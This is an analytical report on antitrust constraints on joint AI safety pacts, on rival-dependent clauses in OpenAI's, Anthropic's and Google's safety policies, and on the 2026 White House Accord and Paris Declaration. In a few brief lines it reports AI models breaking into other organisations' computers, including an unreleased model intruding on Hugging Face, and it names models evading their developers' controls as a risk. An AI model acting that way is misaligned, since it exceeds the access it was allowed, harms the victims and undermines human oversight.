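The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the agreement's only purpose is to restrict what competitors produce, it is illegal per se, and a safety justification is unlikely to change that. If the restriction is a necessary part of a genuine joint project, the rule of reason applies and the companies can defend it. The firm contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

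Even under the rule of reason, the companies' safety justification may fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because courts applying the rule of reason consider how a restraint affects competition, and firms cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. One of the Chamber's respondents cited the case as a possible bar to weighing safety against lost competition.

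Under this distinction, the battery makers could argue that a common fire test helps competition, because buyers who trust the product will buy more of it and can compare brands more easily. They could not make that argument for an agreement to sell 20 percent fewer batteries on the grounds that batteries are dangerous. That agreement might prevent more fires than the test, but it would do so by reducing the supply of batteries.

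An AI company could argue that a pause resembles the fire test, because customers may want systems that someone has had time to check. The argument is stronger for a short delay tied to a particular test than for a general limit on computing power. No court has ruled on an agreement of this kind, so any ranking of the risks is a matter of judgement.

| What AI companies might do together | Likely risk | What could change it |
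|---|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks, flaws and incidents | Low | Adding prices, costs or release plans |
| Run the same tests and publish the results | Fairly low | Agreeing what each company must do with a bad result |
| Release no model that fails an agreed test | Uncertain | Who sets the pass mark, and whether outsiders can meet it |
| Cap computing power or coordinate release dates | High | A law or exemption that permits it |
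| Deny outsiders chips or cloud service | High | A government restriction that replaces the private one |
| Ask for a law that binds every developer | Low | Using the campaign as a sham |

Sharing information about threats has the firmest support. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of technical data on cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to the Mondaq analysis, exchanges of model vulnerabilities and incident reports could be treated similarly, but release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation are closer to the competitive decisions the law protects. A company is still free to slow down on its own.

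Common tests become riskier as more depends on them. As the newsletter aicentral points out, a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. If three large developers choose a test that costs €20 million to run, a small one may have to stay out of the market however safe its model is. Exclusive safety programmes raise a related problem. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure, got access to a powerful model that outsiders could not use. The newsletter cites a ProMarket analysis arguing that the arrangement could violate the Sherman Act.

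Refusing chips or cloud service to outsiders would come closest to the dressmakers' boycott, because a developer cannot train a large model without computing power. Such a refusal is worse when the cloud company partly owns a competing developer. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic, so a cloud company that turned away an outsider at the signatories' request could also profit from weakening a competitor of the developer it invested in. Ferguson had already said in August that he worried more about monopolies in chips and energy than about competition between AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

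Competition law treats government restrictions differently from private boycotts. OpenAI reportedly supported a proposal in Congress to limit China's access to advanced chips, and it may lobby for that alongside its rivals. Chip makers that refused Chinese customers because of such a law would be obeying it, but if OpenAI and its rivals asked them to refuse those customers without a law, the AI companies would be organising a boycott.

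Ordinary cooperation against copying can come close to breaking competition law. Semafor mentions reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese firms from replicating their models. They can probably lawfully share the technical signs of an attempt to extract a model, much as banks share signs of fraud. But if they also agreed not to supply any business that used a copied model, they would be repeating the Guild's policy towards shops.

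### Drafting a pact that can survive a challenge

The agreement should let each signatory decide alone whether to deal with an outsider. The battery pact might include the sentence "No signatory is required to refuse, limit or change its dealings with any firm because that firm has not signed." The agreement should also leave prices, sales volumes and launch dates to each company. Meetings need an agenda and a lawyer present, and an independent body should collect any sensitive data and release only totals or pass/fail results.

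Membership should be open to any firm that meets the published conditions, and firms that are refused should have a right of appeal. Fees should rise with sales so that small companies can afford them. If the signatories control something a rival needs in order to compete, such as the only accredited fire laboratory, they should let outsiders use it at a reasonable charge. This removes part of the incentive to join, which is a serious loss for a pact that relies heavily on withholding benefits from outsiders.

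The criteria should measure the danger itself. An outsider with a different battery design could pass a test requiring that no battery catch fire after 30 minutes at 150 degrees, but not a rule requiring the signatories' casing. Some of the people who set the criteria should have no stake in the result. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic pipe. They claimed antitrust immunity on the ground that they were influencing lawmakers, since many governments adopted the association's code. The Supreme Court rejected that claim and upheld their liability.

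Pressure on outsiders is best left to insurers, shops and public buyers, each making their own decisions. Signatories can publish which models have passed, but they should not agree to reward shops that drop an outsider or send shops lists of firms to avoid. If publishing this information does not put enough pressure on outsiders, signatories can ask the government for a rule that applies to everyone.

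Companies should take the pact to the authorities before it starts. A company can describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC issues advisory opinions. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act also partly protects joint research projects. Courts must apply the rule of reason to them, and companies that notify the government can limit the damages they might owe. Miller thinks existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

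None of these routes gives full protection. Guidance and review letters do not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. The request for a letter has to describe the conditional clauses exactly, since a letter approving a common test will not cover an undisclosed promise to cut off outsiders. The drafter can have the pact take effect only once a favourable letter has arrived and the entry threshold is met, so that no signatory has to comply with a clause of doubtful legality while waiting for an answer.

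## Judging the clauses about rivals in AI companies' safety policies

A company that writes a safety policy alone makes no agreement with its competitors, so it largely avoids the antitrust problems of a joint pact. It can still make its duties depend on what those competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so, and Google has given a reason for doing so. Each company is in effect the only signatory to its own policy, so no other signatory can object when it decides that a competitor's actions have triggered the clause, and it can rewrite the clause without anyone else's consent.

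### What OpenAI reserved the right to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with *High* capability, which could significantly increase an existing danger, and during development for a model with *Critical* capability, which could create an unprecedented one.

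OpenAI's clause about rivals, under the heading "Marginal risk", applies if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

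Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on the line "we may adjust our requirements" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the framework. The announcement's next sentence listed the conditions for doing so, so OpenAI had not claimed the unlimited discretion that the line alone suggests.

The full clause is looser than the announcement in one respect, because it also covers a rival that develops a dangerous system without releasing it. A would-be terrorist cannot use an unreleased model unless somebody steals it, so a rival's development of one is a poor reason to weaken the safeguards on a product that millions of people can use.

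Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have released and how well they have protected it. The panel could reason that a high baseline justifies weaker safeguards, though the framework does not say so. OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement only in the clause on marginal risk, so the public might never learn that a rival had influenced the decision.

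OpenAI's clause covers Critical systems as well as High ones. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Read literally, the clause could release OpenAI from some of the safeguards on its most dangerous system if a careless rival had a similar model. A more cautious clause would apply only to High systems.

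Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Two weeks later, the announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the clause, so the 2025 wording is the one to judge until a new text replaces it.

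### How Anthropic changed the role of rivals in its policy

Anthropic's policy used to include an exception that depended on what rivals did. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. It could use the exception only if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, and it then had to press for regulation.

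Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed this arrangement. The stricter measures are now recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix that Anthropic called "Commitments Related to Competitors" describes when rivals' conduct obliges the company to do more. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic sets out three scenarios:

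- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has developed or will imminently develop a *highly capable* model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that same argument. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work until it can.
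- **A competitor has found a better safeguard.** It has strong evidence that a rival's measure is significantly better than its own and would cost it no more than it cost the rival. It must make a significant effort to reach that standard, but need not delay anything.

The third scenario is unusual among conditional clauses because a rival's good conduct adds to the company's own obligations. If several developers adopted such a clause, one company's improvement could spread to the rest without a pact. The weak point is the condition about cost, because Anthropic would have to estimate what a safeguard had cost a competitor, and competitors rarely publish that.

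Critics focused on what Anthropic had given up. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but argued that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them would make coordination between companies harder. In a second post, he added that Anthropic could change the new policy at any time, so everything depended on trust.

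Zvi's summary describes the main change fairly but leaves out a qualification. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one (Anthropic, 2026). However, this gives outsiders no way to hold the company to a pause, whereas the old promise gave them one, at least in principle.

### The policies and the eight questions

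The table applies the eight questions about escape clauses, illustrated earlier with the battery makers' pact, to each company's wording. Anthropic's column covers the first two scenarios, since only those can require a delay. Google's column covers only the company's looser statement that some safeguards depend on others providing similar protection.

| Question | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, 2026 |
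|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts? | Any other frontier AI developer | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | "All relevant organizations" |
| Which act is the trigger? | Developing or releasing a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A competitor catching up, or one competitor being unable to show that its risks are contained | By implication, failing to provide similar protection |
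| What evidence does it take? | Rigorous confirmation, by no stated method | Clear or strong evidence before the duty to delay applies | Not specified |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal panel | Anthropic, using its "best judgment" | Not specified |
| How much does the duty relax? | Safeguards in one capability area, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise | The duty to delay falls away completely | Not specified |
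| What floor remains? | Safeguards more protective than the rival's | The measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do | The measures outside the passage |
| Who must hear of it? | The public, with no deadline | Nobody in particular | Not specified |
| How does the duty return? | Not specified | When the evidence again fits one of the scenarios | Not specified |

Google's passage contains a reason for an escape clause but no actual clause. Nobody could tell when Google had relied on the passage, or show that Google had relied on it wrongly. Anyone negotiating with Meta or xAI should request the current wording of their frameworks and ask the same questions about it.

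The most important difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses is how they treat uncertainty about rivals. OpenAI stays bound unless it can confirm that a rival has acted unsafely. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so the duty does not apply when it cannot tell what they are doing. Such uncertainty is normal, because AI developers know little about one another's unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to say whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

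Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and four competitors are close to having one. Three of them can show that their risks are contained, and the fourth publishes nothing. The first scenario does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and the second does not apply because Anthropic lacks strong evidence about one of the four. Because one competitor is silent, Anthropic has no duty to delay, although most of the industry is behaving well. A drafter could improve the policy by requiring the company to match the safest competitors unless it has evidence that a named one is unsafe.

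OpenAI's floor also needs care because it depends on the rival's safeguards. If those safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet that condition by stopping 51 percent. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise provides some protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. Anthropic's floor does not depend on a rival. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters on what the model will answer and controls against theft.

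Neither company lets outsiders make the decision. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not assess the substance of its decisions. Anthropic also has outside experts review some of its regular risk reports, and they may publish their disagreements. It could ask those experts whether its evidence about competitors was sound, which would be a small change to the existing arrangement.

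### When one more unsafe system adds little

The argument behind these clauses is about *marginal risk*, the extra risk that one company's product adds to the existing risk. Suppose a rival has released a model that will explain to anyone how to make a known poison. If OpenAI's model would also explain it, the number of poisonings might hardly change. A safeguard that blocked the explanation would then cost OpenAI money and annoy honest chemists, with almost no benefit to the public.

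This reasoning is sound if three factual conditions hold. Criminals must be able to use the rival's model, which they cannot do if it is too expensive or blocked in their country. The model must be about as helpful to them as OpenAI's. It must also stay available without safeguards, which is likely if the rival has published it for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. If the rival runs the model on its own computers, it can add safeguards at any time.

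The argument also depends on the baseline. OpenAI chooses a good one for deciding how dangerous a model is. It measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's reckless release in 2026 cannot make a High model seem less dangerous. If the company compared each model with whatever was on the market, the standard would weaken with every release. Under its clause about rivals, OpenAI takes the market into account only later, when it decides how much protection a High model needs.

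Another problem arises when both companies use the argument. Suppose criminals would carry out ten attacks a year with help from an unsafe model, and either company's model would be enough.

| Which models are unsafe | Attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the first company's | 10 |
| Only the second company's | 10 |
| Both | 10 |

If both models are unsafe, the two companies together cause all ten attacks, but each can truthfully say that fixing only its own model would prevent none of them. The marginal-risk argument gives neither a reason to go first. An escape clause therefore needs a rule for when it ends, and OpenAI's has none. If one company repairs its model, the other becomes responsible for all ten attacks from that day and should have to restore its safeguards.

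### Two firms that each cite the other

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival should keep companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. For example, two companies might both have OpenAI's clause and safeguards that stop 90 percent of dangerous requests. If one breaks its promise and drops to 80 percent, the clause lets the other drop to 81. The first cannot use the clause to go lower, because it would have to stay above 81. The weakening therefore stops after one step, provided that each company knows exactly how protective the other's safeguards are.

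Companies do not know exactly how strong each other's safeguards are. Suppose each underestimates the other's level by 5 percentage points, treats any gap as a lack of comparable safeguards, and sets its own level one point above its estimate of the other's.

| Step | First company stops | Second company stops |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| First company reacts | 86% | 90% |
| Second company reacts | 86% | 82% |
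| First company reacts again | 78% | 82% |
| Second company reacts again | 78% | 74% |

Each company believes at every step that it is the more careful of the two. The share of dangerous requests that get through has risen from 10 percent to 22 percent at one company and 26 percent at the other, though neither set out to cheat. A company that wants to save money also has a reason to err in this direction.

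The other conditions in OpenAI's clause might interrupt the slide. Rigorous confirmation should catch an error of 5 points if the rival cooperates, and a public acknowledgement gives the rival a chance to object. The condition about overall risk helps less, because each step is small enough to look harmless. A drafter could add an absolute minimum, such as 85 percent in this example, that binds both companies whatever they believe about each other.

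### Harms that add up

In the poison example, the two models are substitutes, so the second adds little danger. Other dangers accumulate, because each company that runs a dangerous system without adequate protection creates a separate chance that it will lose control of the system or that thieves will steal it.

Suppose each unsafe system has a 2 percent chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. Two such systems create a yearly risk of just under 4 percent, and if ten companies each run one, the risk is about 18 percent. The tenth company adds about 1.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the first did, but it could call its contribution small beside the 17 percent already there. All ten could make that argument, even though their combined risk is about nine times the risk from one system alone.

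A clause based on marginal risk should therefore separate the two kinds of danger. A company may reasonably relax a filter on information freely available from a rival's model, but a rival's carelessness doesn't justify relaxing protection against theft or against a system acting on its own. The company's own precautions still prevent a separate disaster in those cases. OpenAI's clause applies by capability area, without making this distinction. Its cybersecurity category, for instance, includes both criminals using the model and the model evading OpenAI's own controls.

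Even for information, the second model can matter if criminals use the two together. One might be good at planning an attack and the other at writing the software for it. The number of attacks would then rise above ten, but comparing the models only with each other would not reveal the increase.

These problems would be easier to see if companies published the total risk as well as the risk each one adds. Zvi notes that Anthropic's risk reports are meant to disclose when a model poses a serious absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk rivals have already created. This disclosure is useful because it shows readers how large the shared danger is.

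### Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about the possibility that AI systems will soon develop their own successors. The company indicated that it would slow down if other developers verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's offer is closer to an entry threshold than to an escape clause, because Anthropic owes nothing until others act. The commentator behind Tech Trenches, a technology blog, called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". This criticism assumes that the offer requires every rival to slow down. If it does, the criticism is persuasive, because a single small developer could keep the offer from ever taking effect. If seven other developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of slowing down, the chance that all seven would do so is 48 percent. If Anthropic also had an independent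 90 percent chance of verifying each slowdown, the chance that all seven would slow down and be verified is 23 percent.

On a narrower reading, only the developers near the frontier have to slow down, which makes the offer more serious. With three rivals at the same odds, there would be a 53 percent chance that all of them slowed down verifiably. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by naming the companies whose conduct counts and saying what evidence it would accept. Until it does, it can decline to slow down on the ground that some other developer has not.

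The defence of these clauses is Anthropic's argument that restraint by one developer hands the lead to another that may be less careful. There is some evidence for the first half of this argument. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. This is the company's own estimate, but a four-month delay in a fast-moving industry probably reduced its lead at least somewhat.

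The second half is harder to establish. The defence works only if the company really is safer than whoever would overtake it, and every developer is inclined to think so of itself. Racing may also make the careful company less safe. Suppose a careful leader has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 20 percent chance, so that handing over the lead doubles the danger. If staying ahead leaves the careful company so little time for safety work that its own risk rises to 22 percent, stopping would be safer. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, so the defence cannot settle in general whether the clauses are justified.

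The defence is consistent with a developer taking some steps alone. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported. In the same essay Amodei called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That second promise depends on what Anthropic believes, not on its rivals, and outsiders cannot check those beliefs either.

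### Whether any company has used its clause

No AI company appears to have publicly invoked a clause of this kind by early December 2026. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is some evidence that the company has not invoked it. Its Safety Advisory Group could still have accepted weaker safeguards because of the baseline risk from other companies, since doing so requires no announcement.

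The absence of an announcement is much less informative in Anthropic's case. If the company lacks evidence about its competitors, its duty to delay never begins, so it has nothing to invoke. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic said that a situation in which one developer paused while others continued "has not yet arisen".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The policy intends the threshold to reflect its definition of a highly capable model, on which the first two scenarios depend. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released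 model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

If Anthropic will imminently have a highly capable model, the first scenario requires a delay only if the company also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. That is unlikely, given that Amodei himself describes a lead of several months. The second scenario requires strong evidence that every competitor near this level can show its risks are contained. Such evidence would be hard to find after a year in which several developers' systems broke into other organisations' computers. Anthropic may therefore have crossed its most serious threshold without either scenario requiring a delay. It still has the duties that do not depend on rivals, such as logging all important AI development work and getting an outside review of its risks.

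The declaration is consistent with one argument for the new policy. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's view that the old version gave it a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, since doing so could lead to very costly measures or a pause. In 2026 the company declared the threshold met partly on the basis of forecasts, which a company looking for an excuse not to declare it is unlikely to have done. But the declaration also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under the old policy, and one case is not enough to tell how much of the candour came from the change. Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold twice that year, in April and in July, and a duty is weaker if the company bound by it can redefine what triggers it.

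So far companies have relaxed their duties by rewriting the policy instead of using the exception. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without needing a trigger. It cited competition, and its board approved the new text. In April 2025 OpenAI likewise moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion out of its framework without waiting for any rival to act. Strict conditions on an escape clause have little effect if the company can replace the policy more easily than it can meet them. A policy could close this gap by delaying any change that weakens it, for instance until 90 days after the change is published, unless the company meets the conditions of the escape clause.

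### What California's law and the EU code change

A voluntary policy has no outside enforcer, but two sets of public rules now apply to the largest developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law mostly holds a company to what the company has published, and it does not set a minimum level of safeguards.

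Under SB 53, a company can therefore lawfully lower a safeguard when a rival does something specified in its published framework, because it is still following that framework. The conditions on the exception become enforceable along with the rest of the framework, so a company that promised rigorous confirmation of the rival's action and had only a rumour would be in breach. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

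This matters less than it might, because neither company uses its policy on rivals as its legal framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53, and that document contains no clause about rivals. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI's right to adjust its safeguards therefore releases it only from its voluntary promises, and it remains bound by its legal framework.

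OpenAI can also amend the legal framework, and it commits to publishing any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. SB 53 sets the same limit. A company that wanted to respond to a rival could therefore lower its published standard first and explain afterwards, as long as it did not mislead anyone about what it was doing. The law makes this more visible than a quiet change to an internal practice, but it does not require the company's reasons to be good.

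The California law is stricter on marginal risk than the companies' clauses in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source, but only if that source is not a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore cite a chemistry textbook, but not a rival's unsafe model, to show that the risk from its own model's answer falls outside the law's scope. It could still mention the rival in its risk assessment.

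The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works differently. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act also binds developers that don't sign, so Meta, which declined in 2025, still has to comply by other means. Each provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks from its own model, even if a rival fails to do so.

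OpenAI says that, under the code, it does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's remaining risks are above an acceptable level. The test concerns risks "stemming from the model", and the framework makes no allowance for what a competitor has released. However, it lets the company draw on market analysis and on what it learns from other deployed models, so the state of the market could influence what OpenAI considers acceptable. If that influence always favoured the company, European regulators would presumably question it closely.

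A rival's unsafe release could even add to a developer's work in Europe. OpenAI has to record the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, and to update its report on a model if those reasons are materially undermined. If criminals could combine a rival's new model with OpenAI's to do something neither model could do alone, the earlier assessment of OpenAI's model would be out of date.

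An exception in a voluntary policy cannot release a company from the AI Act, and it releases a company from SB 53 only if the company includes it in the framework it publishes under that law. OpenAI could move its clause on rivals into its SB 53 framework, which currently has no such exception. But the attorney general could then enforce OpenAI's promises to confirm the facts, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

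## Drafting a joint AI safety pact when some developers stay out

A company that writes its own safety policy binds only itself. By December 2026 AI developers had also signed two joint pacts, one at the White House and one in Paris, but neither appears to make a signatory's duties depend on what outsiders do. Amodei and others also want to limit how fast AI improves. A pact with such limits would need to tie signatories' duties to outsiders' actions, because an outsider that ignored the limits could overtake the signatories.

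### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text covers companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
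2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The Accord's wording is weak. It says the signatories "believe each company should implement" these layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment, objects that nobody could prove such a statement false. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. A later sentence more firmly describes the companies as "committed to doing this", but the Accord has no penalties.

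One passage of the White House AI accord covers "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", whether or not it signed. But no duty begins, shrinks or ends because of what a non-signatory does, at least in the long extracts quoted by ANI and in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although the heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch where the others agreed to it (Stan 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly drafted the text, called it a start and "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Its undemanding terms make it easier for other companies to join. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*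 noted that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

The original text had no timetable. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and set one, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance. These dates make the Accord easier to check, because whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline is a yes-or-no question.

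### The Paris Declaration

Nine companies and the leaders of nine countries signed a second pact, the Paris Declaration, on 9 November. (BetaKit counted ten companies, but *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine.) Frontier developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks, and to having a way to shut down models under their control, even during training. They support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". This pact doesn't make commitments conditional on what non-signatories do either. It was still open to new endorsements when BetaKit covered it.

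| Company | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Signed | Not on the list |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Not on the list |

*Selected companies, as of the declaration's publication on 10 November 2026.*

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. A new pact that started with those two would leave out Google, which may be close enough to overtake them.

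### What developers do alone and what depends on rivals

Staff at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. Amodei gave a similar title to a September essay that set out a three-step plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises the essay. By pacing, he meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that it is safe, without halting progress. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

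His first step was for each developer to admit *embedded evaluators*, independent inspectors with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. The second step, common standards and limits on pace among developers in democratic countries, depends on rivals joining and partly on government permission.

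The third step is coordination with governments such as China's. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes four levels, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release, then limit how fast AI can improve itself, and finally limit the overall pace of AI development or pause it.

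In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced what Anthropic would do without one. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader pacing. The speed limit would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. It is meant to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

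Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait for itself. It applies after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier", and it exempts work on safety and security. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

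| Measure | Who acts | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic first, then OpenAI | No |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic | No |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | No |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Every frontier developer | Yes, through a law |
| Common standards and limits on pace | Developers in democratic countries | Yes |
| Limits that include China | Governments | Yes |

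OpenAI's position is partly similar. Altman wrote that pacing would be "well worth" its cost and that the company didn't need to wait for a law before working on safety. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed shared capability thresholds, which other developers would also have to adopt.

The measures that do not depend on rivals are hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and that it decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. The blogger still believed that Anthropic had delayed something, because it told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a filing on 26 October, and a false statement in that filing would carry legal risk. Anthropic would need an outside inspector to prove that it had kept to both measures.

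Amodei argues that a company acting alone can also change what its rivals do. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators is consistent with this, but evaluators burden a company far less than lost research time does. Anthropic's 14 days are well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants for everyone, which suggests that his company would not take on the full burden alone.

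### What a wait costs in lead time

Suppose a developer finishes three frontier models a year and waits 60 days each time. If it recovers none of that time, it loses 180 days of progress a year. With a 14-day wait, it loses at most 42 days, the same as Anthropic's six-week delay.

The real loss should be smaller because research continues during the wait, with the help of older models. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a developer that waits *w* days loses *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of progress. If the model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait loses 30 days, because the developer does in 60 days what it could have done in 30.

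| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a quarter | 8 days | 36 days | 54 days |
| It doubles the speed | 21 days | 90 days | 135 days |
| So much that research without it hardly counts | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |

*Progress lost per year, with three frontier models a year.*

Reuters reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure compares progress with AI help to progress without it. A single new model presumably adds less over its predecessor, so the first row may be closest to the present. The last row describes the danger that the wait is meant to prevent, so the disadvantage of waiting is greatest when the wait is most needed.

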